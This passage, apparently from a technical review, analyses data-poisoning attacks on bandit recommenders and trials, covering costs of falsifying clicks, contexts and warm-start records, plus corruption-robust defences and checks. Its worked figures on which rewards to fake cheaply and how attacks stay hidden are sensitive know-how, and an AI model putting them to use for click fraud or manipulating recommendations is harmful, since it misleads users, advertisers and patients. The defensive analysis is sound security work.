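The public log covers about 46 million visits in the first ten days of May 2009. Ma and colleagues needed a fixed pool of articles, so they used the visits from 7:25 to 10:35 am on 1 May, when the pool held the same 20 articles. They trained a bandit on the first 8,000 visits and tested it on 163,667 later ones. (The period contained 243,667 visits, so 72,000 are unaccounted for, but the published percentages fit a training log of 8,000.) The bandit used OFUL, which is very similar to LinUCB but calculates the size of its bonus differently.

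A reader type in this test is one exact combination of Yahoo's six numbers. The researchers attacked three types separately, each time targeting the article with the lowest score for that type. Each recorded reward had to be 0 or 1, which makes it hard to find the smallest set of changes that works, so they let the software choose values between 0 and 1 and then rounded them. They tried 10,000 cut-off points for rounding and kept the one that worked with the fewest changes. This method does not guarantee the smallest possible number of changes.

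All three attacks succeeded:

| Reader type | Times in test visits | Rewards changed | Share of the log | Share of the target article's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | About 21% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | About 2% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | About 5% |

The last column is not in the paper. The figure of 1.0% in the first case makes the attack look much smaller than it was, because every change turned a non-click on the target article into a click. If Yahoo served the 20 articles evenly, the target had about 400 of the 8,000 records, and the attacker falsified about a fifth of them.

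The first attack is even larger in proportion to the clicks. Ma and colleagues report a "poisoning effort ratio", √(Σδᵢ²) / √(Σrᵢ²), which compares the size of the changes with that of the original rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the square root of the number of changes divided by the number of clicks. The first attack's ratio was 0.572, so the whole log had only about 251 clicks, and adding 82 increased the total by a third. An average article would have had about 13 clicks, and the attack would have raised its click rate from 3% to 24%, which an editor would probably notice. The nine changes in the second attack would have raised it to only about 5%, which could pass for ordinary popularity.

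The ratio measures the size of the changes to the rewards, not the number of records changed. Reducing every reward by 26% gives a ratio of 0.26 with all the records changed. In the Yahoo log, 17 false clicks would give the same ratio with only 0.2% of the records changed. Ma and colleagues misread the ratio in their 100 trials on artificial data, which used five actions, ten features and 1,000 past rounds. Every attack succeeded and the median ratio was 0.26, from which they conclude that an attacker needs to manipulate about 26% of the rewards.

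### When the attack is impossible

In the earlier example, the site sorts its readers into young and older, with one feature for each group. If it has never shown two of its articles to an older reader, its estimates of both articles for older readers are zero, whatever rewards the attacker writes into the log. Only the bonuses differ, and rewards do not affect them. If one of these articles is the target and the other has the larger bonus, the attack cannot succeed.

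Ma and colleagues prove that their attack is impossible exactly when the target article and some rival both lack a past record that bears on the target reader, and the target's bonus is smaller than that rival's bonus plus ε.

More varied data removes this protection. Once the site has shown the target article to a single older reader, the attacker can change that record. In a small example with three features, one extra record for a rival article shrank the set of protected contexts from a disc to a line segment. With plentiful data, only an all-zero context remains protected, and no Yahoo reader has one because the sixth number in each reader's context is always 1. Exploration therefore improves the system's choices but also exposes more types of reader to this attack.

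The proof assumes that a reward can take any value, but a click can only be recorded as 0 or 1. Suppose the log has only one useful record, in which an older reader was shown the target article, and LinUCB uses the cautious α of 2.36. A false click gives the target an estimate of 0.5 and a bonus of 1.67, for a total of 2.17. A rival that no older reader has seen scores 2.36 on its bonus alone, so the attack fails, though it would succeed at an α of 0.2.

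When an attack is possible, the attacker also has to change more records as the log grows. If articles A and B had 4,000 showings each, with the same click rates as before, the number would rise from 13 to 121.

A bandit without context protects no readers, because every record of an action counts towards the same estimate. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) prove that an offline attack on such a bandit is always possible if rewards can take any value. They simulated 1,000 attacks with five actions and 1,000 past rounds. All succeeded, with effort ratios below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for an upper confidence bound algorithm. The ratio was probably lowest for the upper confidence bound algorithm because it gives rarely chosen actions a large bonus, so the target's score was already close to the others.

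False rewards cannot influence the articles a bandit picks at random, however. MSN's bandit picked at random on a third of visits, so with 20 articles to choose from, an attacker could make it show the target article on only slightly more than two thirds of visits.

### Effects on other readers

An attack on one type of reader also changes what others see. Ma and colleagues measured this "side effect" as the share of test visits on which the bandit chose a different article after the attack:

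| Target reader type | Visits by that type | Visits with a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 54%, or about 88,000 |
| Middle | 106 | 7.5%, or about 12,000 |
| Least frequent | 1 | 50%, or about 82,000 |

The effects spread because readers share features. The sixth feature has the same value for all Yahoo readers, so a false click that raises its weight raises the article's score for everyone. Only the target article's rewards changed, so every changed choice must be a switch to or from that article. Most were presumably switches to it, so the article with the lowest score for one type of reader appeared on about half of all visits.

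Ma and colleagues suggest that operators could detect an attack by looking for such changes. They describe the 7.5% in the middle case as extremely small, but it is still more than 100 changed visits for every visit by the target type.

In their artificial data, side effects shrank as the number of features grew, with medians of 44%, 9% and 3.5%. The researchers conclude that attacks on systems with many features will be hard to detect by their side effects. That may not hold for real readers, because the artificial contexts pointed evenly in all directions, so few resembled the target, whereas the contexts of Yahoo's readers share a constant and mostly belong to a few clusters.

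### Access to the log

The attacker in these tests knows the algorithm and every past record, and can rewrite any reward. Few outsiders would have that much access to a company's systems, and someone who did could probably change the policy directly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is a likely method of attack, but better evidence of how strongly a policy depends on a small number of records. The choice of target made the task harder than it might be in practice, since promoting the second-best article would take fewer changes.

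Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, defend the assumption that an attacker can access the rewards by pointing out that large services use separate systems to choose the action, attach the reward and update the policy. An attacker might alter a reward as it passes between these systems.

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic that an attacker could overwrite real users' feedback. In their example of a restaurant app, an attacker can't change thousands of customers' ratings but can register fake accounts and use them to rate any restaurant, including ones the app has never recommended to those accounts.

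Being able to add records but not rewrite them limits an attacker more when lowering a score than when raising one. In the earlier example, 13 false clicks on article B would put it ahead of A, whether the attacker added records or rewrote them. Lowering A's estimate below B's would take about 600 added false non-clicks, compared with 13 rewritten records.

An attacker can also alter the software that calculates the rewards, without changing any records. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) studied bandits that compare image generators using a scoring model downloaded from a public website. Small, carefully chosen changes to the scoring model's weights controlled the bandit's choices almost every time, while random changes did not.

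Hosseini and colleagues show that this kind of attack is possible when the scoring model has more weights than there are conditions for the attacker to meet. Dictating every choice among five generators over 100 rounds requires meeting 380 conditions, far fewer than the number of weights in a modern image model. The researchers' defence stopped only some of the attacks.

### False records before launch

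The Yahoo test stops at the first policy after the attack. On a live site, honest readers would then see the target article and mostly ignore it. Suppose the article has 95 clicks in 400 showings after the first attack, its true click rate is 3%, and the best article's is 5%. Ignoring the bonuses, about 3,750 honest showings would bring its estimated click rate down to 5%. If the article appeared on half of all visits, that would take about six minutes at that morning's average traffic, provided the system kept updating.

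*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) works out how many false records an attacker would need for a lasting effect. It studies "warm-start" bandits, which begin with past data instead of learning from nothing. The attacker can act only before launch, by adding false records to that data. Every false reward must be a valid value, such as a click or a rating from one to five stars. The bandit uses no context.

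False reports of success for the target lose their influence as honest results arrive, but false reports of failure for a rival last longer because the system stops showing the rival. Earlier research on attacks therefore focused on making rivals look bad. Zeng and colleagues point out that real manipulators often promote their own items instead, as when Amazon sellers pay for five-star reviews of their products.

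They show that praise is necessary when the target's true reward is close to the minimum. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the target's true reward is almost zero, and the attacker wants an upper confidence bound algorithm to choose it in every one of T rounds. The attacker has to hold the target's recorded average at some level ρ despite almost T honest failures, which takes about Tρ false successes. Each of the K − 1 rivals needs enough false failures to keep its average and bonus together below about ρ. The total is roughly

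Tρ + 9σ²(K − 1) log T / ρ²,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. A higher ρ requires more praise but fewer false failures. At the cheapest ρ, the first term is exactly twice the second, so two thirds of the false records praise the target.

With ten actions, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the attacker needs the fewest false records when ρ is about 8%. The attack then takes about 82,000 false successes for the target and 41,000 false failures for its rivals. Together these equal 12% of the number of rounds, although the share falls to about 3% for 100 million rounds. The attacker needs far fewer false records if the target is reasonably good. If the target's true reward were certain to be at least 0.3, about 3,000 would be enough, nearly all of them failures for rivals.

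Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, counting four stars or more as a success. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 successes in 669 ratings. In every run, the bandit chose it in every round after launch. But the simulated log started with only five genuine ratings per film. If the attack on ten films needed about as many false records as the formula gives, more than 99.9% of the starting data was false.

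The researchers acknowledge assuming a small genuine log and a system that gives all its past data equal weight. They have not worked out how a larger log would change the amount of falsification needed. More genuine records make an average harder to move, but they also shrink the bonuses the attacker has to overcome.

Past data can mislead a contextual bandit even without an attacker. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which a linear contextual bandit started with data from a biased earlier policy. When the bias was strong, a greedy system kept following the wrong preferences it had learned. An upper confidence bound algorithm did best when the starting data was accurate. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) identifies a similar risk if an operator underestimates how much the old data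 differs from current conditions. Giving old records less weight would limit the harm from both false and outdated data, but the system would then have to explore more after launch.

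## Manipulation during live learning, and algorithms that tolerate it

An attacker who stays connected while the system learns can watch each choice and respond to it, whereas one who can act only before launch has to plant enough false records for their effect to last. Jun and colleagues studied an attacker who sits between the website and the learner. After each choice, this attacker sees the action and the true reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it.

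The attacker wants the learner to choose one target action almost every time, while keeping the attack cost, which is the total size of the changes to the rewards, as low as possible. When the rewards are clicks, the attack cost is the number of clicks the attacker adds or erases.

### Why a good learner is cheap to mislead

Suppose readers click article A on 5% of showings and article B on 3%, and an attacker wants the site to show B. The attacker can erase the clicks on A. A good learner soon stops showing an article that appears to get no clicks, so there are then almost no clicks left to erase. The attacker can instead add clicks to B, but the system then shows B more often, and the attacker has to keep adding clicks for as long as the attack lasts.

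Here are the approximate costs over a million visits, using the one-feature version of LinUCB from the earlier example:

| Method | Learner | Showings of A | Clicks falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all clicks on A | LinUCB, α = 0.2 | 44 | 2 |
| Erase all clicks on A | LinUCB, α = 2.36 | 5,300 | 270 |
| Erase all clicks on A | Epsilon-greedy, ε fixed at 10% | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Add clicks to B | Any of these | Few, except at random | 20,000 |

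With α at 0.2, A's bonus falls to 0.03 after about 44 showings. Its estimate is zero, so it can no longer beat B's genuine 3%. More exploration forces the attacker to tamper with more feedback, because the system keeps showing A. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε never stops trying A, so the amount of tampering required grows in proportion to the traffic.

The versions of the upper confidence bound rule that come with proofs let the bonus grow slowly over time, so they return to A at longer and longer intervals. In the version that Jun and colleagues attacked, the learner chooses each rival of the target at most

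2 + 9(σ²/Δ₀²) log T

times in T rounds, with high probability. Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, and Δ₀ is the extra distance by which the attacker pushes each rival below the target. If the two are equal, the limit is 126 choices in a million rounds and 147 in ten million. The attack cost follows the same pattern and grows like log T, while the learner chooses the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

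In one simulation of epsilon-greedy with two actions, the learner chose the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without it. The attacker's task was easy because the exploration rate fell as 1/t, so the learner made only about ten random choices in the run. Under attack, an upper confidence bound algorithm chose the worse action in all but two of ten million rounds. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, when a few large changes pulled the better action's average down so far that it took a long time to recover.

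Jun and colleagues let the attacker lower a reward by any amount, which is impossible when the reward is a click. Liu and Shroff removed a different assumption by designing an attack that doesn't require knowing the learner's algorithm.

### Attacks on contextual bandits

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to systems that use facts about the reader. In the simplest version, the attacker replaces every reward for a non-target action with random noise that averages zero, and leaves the target's rewards alone. The target then looks best for every type of reader, as long as its true reward is above zero for all of them. This also works when rewards have a fixed minimum, as clicks do.

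The abstract gives the cost as log T, but for an arbitrary algorithm with sublinear regret, the proof establishes only that the cost is also sublinear in T. For LinUCB under the simplest attack, the bound on the number of non-target choices grows like (log T)².

The researchers tested the attacks on four algorithms for a million rounds each. On simulated data, the algorithms chose the target more than 97% of the time on average. On data from MovieLens and from Jester, a collection of joke ratings, the average was above 94%. The lowest rate was 77%, for a linear version of Thompson sampling.

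Exp4, one of the four algorithms, was vulnerable even though it does not assume that rewards follow a stable pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a similar result for bandits without context. An attacker can steer any low-regret algorithm that makes no such assumption towards a target action, and the total change to the rewards is a vanishing share of T. These algorithms are designed to maximise the rewards they receive and cannot detect that those rewards are false.

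All these results depend on the attacker's access. Ordinary click fraudsters cannot use the method in the table that requires the least manipulation, because their bots cannot erase an honest reader's click. Garcelon and colleagues concede that intercepting every reward may hardly be feasible, since companies usually protect the channels that carry rewards with authentication and encryption.

### Altered contexts

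An attacker can also change the data about the reader instead of the rewards. Suppose young readers click article A 6% of the time, and a feature equal to 1 marks a reader as young. If the attacker changes the 1 to a 2 whenever the system is about to show A, the system records a 6% click rate at a feature value of 2. It then learns a weight of 3% and predicts a 3% click rate for the next young reader whose feature is still 1.

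Garcelon and colleagues used this method to steer LinUCB towards a target set containing 30% of the actions. Without the attack, LinUCB chose from that set in 27% to 31% of rounds, depending on the dataset. With it, the share rose to more than 98% on all three datasets. The attack also worked against Thompson sampling on the film and joke ratings, but it had almost no effect in the simulated data, where the share went from 27% to 31%. The attacker has to predict the system's next choice, which is harder when that choice is random.

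Doubling a context would be easy to notice on some systems. In Yahoo's, the sixth number describing each reader was always 1, so doubling the context would change it to 2.

A more realistic attacker uses malware on one person's device to alter the browsing history that the site receives. In simulations with 100 equally common types of reader, Garcelon and colleagues made LinUCB choose the target for one type on at least 88% of that type's visits, compared with less than 1% without the attack. But the attacker had to know the system's internal estimates and alter the context at every visit, so the total amount of alteration kept growing.

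*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes AdvBandit, an attacker that needs no inside knowledge and sees only contexts and choices. It trains a model to imitate the system, uses the model to find small changes that would alter a choice, and saves its limited budget for visits where a change is likely to work and do damage. The attacker also runs its own bandit to learn how to balance damage against the risk of detection.

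Telikani and Gandomi report that AdvBandit caused the attacked systems 2.8 times as much regret as other attacks did. This figure compares attacks, so it does not measure what share of its reward a system would lose. An attacker using AdvBandit must still be able to change the context before it reaches the system.

### Problems that resist a cheap attack

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, found that some problems protect the learner. They studied systems that use one set of weights for all actions, so that evidence about one action changes the estimates for the others. In their example, the true weights are (1, 1), and the attacker wants the system to choose action 1:

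| Action | Features | True reward | Reward if the weights were (w, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + w |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − w |

If the attack succeeded, the system would choose action 1 almost every time. The unaltered rewards from action 1 would then fix the second weight at 1, leaving the attacker able to influence only the first weight, w. But the predicted rewards of actions 2 and 3 always add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, and the system would choose that action over action 1 whatever w is.

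The protection disappears without action 3, because w = −2 lowers action 2's predicted reward to zero. It also depends on the attacker's target. If the target is action 3, weights of (−1, 0) keep its predicted reward at 1 and lower the others to 0 and −1.

In general, write x for the target's features, θ for the true weights and θ′ for the false weights that the attacker wants the system to learn. A cheap attack exists exactly when some θ′ of permitted size satisfies

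xᵀθ′ = xᵀθ, and xₐᵀθ′ < xᵀθ′ for every other action a.

The first condition lets the attacker leave the target's rewards alone. The second makes every rival look worse.

An attack is "cheap" here if its cost grows more slowly than T. The first condition does not apply to an attacker who can change the target's rewards in every round. Bandits without context never have this protection, because they keep a separate average for each action and an attacker can lower one without changing the others. The disjoint version of LinUCB that Yahoo tested has the same weakness, because it learns separate weights for each article.

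It is unclear how often real problems have this protection. Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on simulated problems with 30 actions and 10 features, but redrew each problem until it was open to attack.

### Regret with a corruption budget

The research on defence starts from the total amount of falsification. If the attacker changes the reward in round t by cₜ, the corruption budget is an upper limit C on the sum of the changes:

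Σₜ |cₜ| ≤ C.

When rewards are clicks, C is the largest number of them that the attacker can falsify. Researchers ask how much regret an algorithm suffers for a given C, with regret calculated from the true rewards.

Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme introduced the problem in 2018, for bandits without context. Their algorithm's regret was about C times worse than without corruption. A year later, other researchers found an algorithm for which corruption adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, achieved the same for linear contextual bandits. With d features and T rounds, their regret is at most about

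d√T + dC,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual price of learning, and the second is the price of corruption. An earlier bound for the same problem had C√T in place of C. For a million rounds, dividing both bounds by d, the difference is large:

| Corruption budget C | Earlier bound, √T + C√T | He and colleagues, √T + C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,010 |
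| 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,001,000 | 101,000 |

At a corruption budget of 1,000, the earlier bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing, while the newer one has only doubled. At 100,000, the corruption term is much larger than the statistical term in both bounds.

The guarantee is less useful on short runs. For the largest attack in the Yahoo experiment (82 changed rewards in 8,000 visits), the two terms would be about 89 and 82. With six features, the bound exceeds 1,000 clicks, about four times the number in the log.

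### Giving uncertain records less weight

He and colleagues started from OFUL, the close relative of LinUCB in the Yahoo experiment, and changed how much each record counts. Because false rewards do the most damage when the system has little data about an action, the algorithm gives a record less weight if the system was uncertain when it made the choice:

weight = min(1, τ / u).

Here u is the uncertainty at the time of the choice (LinUCB's bonus without the multiplier α), and τ is a threshold. In the one-feature case with τ = 0.1, the first record about an article gets a tenth of full weight, and records reach full weight after about 180 showings.

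Each unit of falsification can then move the estimate by at most τ, measured relative to the estimate's uncertainty, so a budget of C can move it by at most τC. The algorithm increases its bonuses by the same amount, which leaves an action that looks bad because of false rewards with a bonus large enough for the system to try it again.

The operator has to choose τ, which should be smaller if C is larger, but doesn't know the size of an attack in advance. He and colleagues suggest choosing τ as if C were √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. The regret then stays close to its usual level as long as C is no larger than √T, but the guarantee no longer holds if C exceeds it.

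*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) obtains a similar bound for a harder problem, in which the true rewards may also change in every round. Many algorithms for that problem divide each reward by its propensity, so rewards from rarely chosen actions carry the most weight. An attacker who acts after the choice can wait for those actions and falsify only their rewards. Di and Gu's algorithm avoids this by limiting an action's influence without dividing by its propensity. It still requires C as an input, and its regret is measured against the best single action, so it does not tailor its choices to the reader.

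### Why both sets of results can be true

An algorithm can withstand √T false rewards even though an attack can succeed by changing rewards by a total of only about log T. Liu and Shroff attribute the difference to timing. In the model of Lykouris and his co-authors, the attacker must decide how to change every action's reward before the learner chooses, whereas in the attacks above the attacker sees the choice first.

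Timing matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the guarantee from He and colleagues covers an attacker who acts after the learner chooses. The algorithms also differ in how often they return to an action that looks bad. Ordinary algorithms rarely do, so the log T attacks require little falsification. An algorithm prepared for corruption returns more often, and the attacker must falsify another reward each time.

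In the earlier example with articles A and B, erasing two clicks was enough to make LinUCB with a small α show B almost permanently, which loses about 20,000 clicks over a million visits. If the algorithm by He and colleagues is set up to handle 1,000 false rewards, it loses at most about 2,000 clicks under an attack of that size, ignoring constants. Each showing of B loses 0.02 clicks on average, so the algorithm can show B on at most about 100,000 of the million visits.

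This tolerance raises the regret bound even when there is no attacker. For an algorithm prepared for 20,000 false rewards, the bound would be about 21,000, which is no better than showing everyone B.

He and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. If an algorithm's regret is at most R on every problem without corruption, a corruption budget on the order of R/d is enough to make it lose a fixed share of the available reward on some problem. The lowest achievable R is about d√T, so an algorithm that performs as well as possible on honest data can fail at a budget of about √T. An algorithm with a regret of T^0.75 on honest data could withstand a larger budget.

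Wang and colleagues' attack on Robust Phase Elimination, a corruption-tolerant algorithm, fits this pattern. Over T rounds, the algorithm can withstand a corruption budget that grows more slowly than √T, but the attack falsifies about T^0.8 rewards. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 63,000 falsified rewards against a tolerance of less than 1,000. The attack succeeds by exceeding the budget, so it does not disprove the algorithm's guarantee.

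### Checking rewards

An operator with a second, trusted record can check rewards directly. On a news site, a click normally makes the web server deliver an article page, so the operator could find the click in the server's log even if an attacker had erased it before it reached the learner.

Which records the operator checks matters more than how many. In the attack above that needed the fewest changes, the attacker erased two clicks in a million visits. A random check of 1% of all records would have a 2% chance of including either of them, while checking the 44 showings of article A would find both. Because the learner drops A after so little evidence, the attacker has few clicks to erase and the operator has few records to check before dropping an article.

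Without a trusted record, the operator can look for sudden changes in rewards. Garcelon and colleagues suggest comparing each action's recent average reward with its average in older data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a test could detect their own attack, in which the attacker falsifies rewards one way while learning about the target and another way afterwards. On a news site, however, an article's click rate can also fall because the story is old.

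Checking is also of little use against bots. If software clicks on an article, the server delivers the page, so both records agree. Purchases are harder to falsify than clicks. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a user's device cannot easily alter a reward that depends on a purchase.

### Obstacles to use on live sites

Of the live systems described earlier, MSN ran epsilon-greedy, Target runs LinUCB, and Roblox uses Thompson sampling. These are standard rules, and none of them accounts for false rewards.

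Even an operator who wanted a corruption-tolerant algorithm would find it difficult to adopt one. The algorithms' guarantees assume that a linear model describes the true rewards, and He and colleagues treat any error in the model as corruption. If the model misjudges click rates by one percentage point on every visit, the errors add up to 10,000 over a million visits even without an attacker, which is ten times the budget of 1,000.

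Ordinary exploration gives some protection without these assumptions. Suppose MSN's pool held 20 articles, 19 with a click rate of 5% and the attacker's target with 3%. At MSN's exploration rate of 33%, the other 19 would receive about 313,500 random showings in every million visits. To keep them looking worse than the target, the attacker would have to erase about 6,300 of those articles' clicks per million visits, which is every 17 minutes at 1,000 visits a second.

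## Which properties make a deployment attractive to manipulate

Most of the attackers in those experiments and proofs can read the system's records or alter its rewards before they reach the learner. Someone with just a web browser can only add visits and clicks. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much effort it takes to change the system's choices with false results, how much a changed choice is worth, and how easily the change could be mistaken for normal behaviour.

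### What makes manipulation cheap

On a news site, the rewards are clicks, which are rare and can come from anyone who opens the page. If one article gets clicks on 3% of showings and another on 5%, 100 showings of each produce about three clicks and five. Three false clicks on the weaker article are enough to put it ahead.

A new article is easier still to move. In the earlier example, which used the scoring rule of Li and colleagues, article A had five clicks in 100 showings and a score of 0.069. Article B was new and had no clicks in three showings. Suppose a manipulator clicks on B at its fourth showing, and nobody else ever does:

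| Fourth showing of B | B's score afterwards | Showings before A takes over |
|---|---|---|
| No click | 0.089 | 8 |
| One false click | 0.289 | 30 |

The false click raises B's estimate by 20 percentage points, while a false click on A's next showing would have raised A's estimate by about one. It also gives honest readers more time to click on B, which would keep B in place for longer. If B's true click rate is 3%, there is a 55% chance that at least one honest reader clicks in the 26 showings after the false click. Without the false click, the chance of an honest click before B loses its place is 14%.

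Live systems update in batches, which makes the false click matter more. If a busy site relearned after every visit, the 22 extra showings would be over in a fraction of a second. At 1,000 visits a second, with a new model every 5 minutes, the scores at the moment of the update instead determine what is shown on about 300,000 visits, and no editor approves them first. Frequent updates let a false click affect what is shown before anyone can check it, but they also let honest readers' clicks correct the scores sooner.

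Propensity weighting gives some clicks extra influence for a different reason. MSN explored on 33% of visits. If its pool holds 30 articles, the favourite has a propensity of 0.681 and each of the others 0.011. Under the weighting that Agarwal and colleagues use, a click on an article that appears only through exploration counts about 91 times, compared with about 1.5 times for the favourite. Here is what a manipulator would need to raise an article's estimated click rate by two points in a log of 100,000 visits:

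| Article | Weight of one click | False clicks needed | False visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 1.5 | 1,362 | 2,000 |
| Any other | 91 | 22 | 2,000 |

The last column is the same for both because a manipulator can click only on articles the page shows, and an article with a propensity of 0.011 appears about once in 91 visits. The weighting does not reduce the number of visits the manipulator needs, but 22 clicks are much harder to notice than 1,362.

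Less exploration makes manipulation easier because each exploratory click carries more weight. In its guidance for Azure Personalizer, Microsoft suggested that some customers start with 30% exploration and reduce it to 10%. With 30 articles, that change would raise the weight of an exploratory click from 100 to 300, so about seven false clicks would have the same effect as 22 at the original rate.

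### What makes it pay

Michael Smith and the operators of Methbot were paid directly for false streams and views. A manipulator who changes a policy earns from honest visitors instead. If one of MSN's 5-minute models favours an article, that article gets about 204,000 of the 300,000 visits. At a true click rate of 3%, that is about 6,100 clicks. If each were worth one cent in advertising, the publisher would earn $61, whereas Smith would have earned about $8 from 2,000 streams.

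A deployment gives many more people a reason to interfere when outsiders can supply its actions as well as its rewards. At Yahoo and MSN, a stranger would have had difficulty getting an article into the pool because editors chose the candidates. An advertising auction, however, is open to anyone who can pay, and Smith had no trouble getting hundreds of thousands of machine-made songs onto streaming services.

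Some evidence suggests that people want to buy this kind of influence. Spotify's *Artificial streaming* warns musicians about companies that charge a fee and promise to get a song prioritised in Spotify's recommendations. Spotify says the promises are false, and it has an interest in saying so, but the offers suggest that some musicians are willing to pay. In advertising, Google's *About invalid traffic* gives the example of false showings meant to lower an advertiser's click-through rate. Their only purpose is to change an estimate or a report. Google does not say how common they are.

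The value of a change also depends on how many people it reaches. MSN's model served tens of millions of readers, while a false step count in HeartSteps affects only one participant's prompts.

### What hides it

A site-wide average can hide a large change in a small group. If false clicks raise an article's click rate from 3% to 24% among 1% of readers and leave it unchanged among the rest, the overall rate rises only to 3.2%. The effect stays within one group only if the system keeps its groups fairly separate. Yahoo's readers shared features, so in the attacks by Ma and colleagues, false clicks aimed at one type of reader changed what many others saw.

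Ordinary variation also makes manipulation harder to detect. Complex's improvement over its editors varied so much from day to day that an attack that halved it would have looked normal. In advertising, most showings get no response even without an attack. Garcelon and colleagues point out that very low rewards are plausible there, whereas they would reveal an attack in some other applications. An ad with a true click rate of 2% gets no clicks in 100 showings about 13% of the time, but a toothbrush that records no brushing for 100 sessions is clearly faulty or unused.

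Partial feedback also hides the damage from manipulation. If false data pushes a good article off the page, a system like Target's, which makes no random choices, may have no data showing that it lost clicks.

### Four settings compared

The table uses the deployments described earlier as examples, so other sites and trials may differ.

| | News | Advertising | Phone prompts | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
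| Source of the reward | Readers' browsers | Visitors' browsers, sometimes sales records | Sensors in a toothbrush or wristband | Clinic staff and laboratories |
| Delay before learning | About 15 minutes at MSN | Minutes for clicks, days or weeks for purchases | One night to one week | Often months or years |
| Volume | Thousands of visits a second at MSN | About 200,000 events a day at TrackRevenue | About 11,000 decisions in all of Oralytics | 12 babies in the ECMO trial, often a few hundred patients |
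| Who gains from false results | Publishers, political campaigns | Publishers, advertisers, competitors | Almost nobody, though impostors may enrol for payment | Anyone with a financial stake in a treatment |
| Access needed | A browser and an article in the pool | A browser, plus an ad or a website | Enrolment and a device | A role in recording outcomes |
| Existing checks | Editors, comparison with the editors' order | Click filters, sales records, prosecution | Registration by staff, daily monitoring | Rules fixed in advance, staff who don't know the probabilities, regulators |
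| Harm if it succeeds | Poor or slanted stories for many readers | Wasted budgets, honest ads pushed out | Useless or missing prompts | Patients on a worse treatment, perhaps approval of a poor drug |

Advertising has the most of these properties. Outsiders supply both the ads and the clicks, every click involves a payment, and low response rates are normal. Outsiders also supply the clicks in news recommendation, but editors choose the articles, which keeps most profit-seekers out. Editorial selection is less of an obstacle to someone who wants to promote or bury a story the editors have already accepted.

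### Small samples and measured outcomes in health care

The health deployments seem unattractive to outsiders. A fraudster cannot use a rented server to pose as a patient at a dental clinic in Los Angeles. Devices and laboratories measure the outcomes, and nobody earns money when an app sends more prompts. None of the prosecutions described earlier involved a health algorithm, but that is weak evidence because so few of these systems have run.

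However, a small sample gives each participant more influence over the algorithm. Oralytics pooled its data, so if five people had joined by an early update, one of them supplied about a fifth of the records. The algorithm updated once a week, so a false record could influence 14 decisions for every other participant over the following week, a tenth of each person's time in the trial. A single misrecorded outcome can also shift the next patient's treatment, as in the example of Thompson's rule, and a trial has no steady flow of genuine clicks to correct the error within minutes.

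The algorithms also run without much supervision. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* warns that without dedicated monitoring, failures in these systems can spread "rapidly and silently". The warning is about faults, not fraud, but a plausible false record would be harder to notice than a fault. Trella and colleagues describe how the Oralytics software kept malformed data out of the learning algorithm, but a false brushing session in the correct format would have passed that test. They also kept the probability of a prompt within a fixed range and set thresholds for sending too many or too few, which would have contained some of the damage.

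In a treatment trial, insiders are best placed to falsify results. A company whose drug is on trial may have far more to gain than any click fraudster, and a staff member who records outcomes can falsify them without bots. Conventional trials have this weakness too, but adaptive allocation adds an immediate harm, because a false result can change the next patient's treatment as well as the trial's conclusion.

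On balance, health systems are less likely targets than news or advertising, but each false record in them matters more. Their low volume makes manipulation easier to detect, because a trial's staff can check every outcome against the patient's medical record, whereas a newspaper cannot investigate every click.

### Ordinary safeguards and their costs

In advertising, outsiders supply the rewards, so operators try to filter out false ones. Google uses automated filters, machine learning and manual review. These checks run after the ad has appeared, so a bandit has to wait for the results or learn from clicks that may later turn out to be false.

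Google freezes an advertiser's campaign figures at the end of each month. If it detects a false click later, it may refund the money, but it leaves the main figures unchanged and shows the corrected ones in a separate report. An advertiser that trained its own bandit on the main figures would keep learning from clicks that Google had already refunded. Similarly, according to Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams*, some false streams remain in the detailed data that artists see after the company has corrected the public totals. Spotify's policy is stricter for its own recommendations, where a stream should not help a song once the company detects that the stream is artificial.

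Filters also remove some honest clicks. If a filter discards 10% of them at random, the system needs about 11% more visits to collect the same number. The loss is worse if the discarded clicks come mostly from particular people, because the system then learns less about them than about everyone else.

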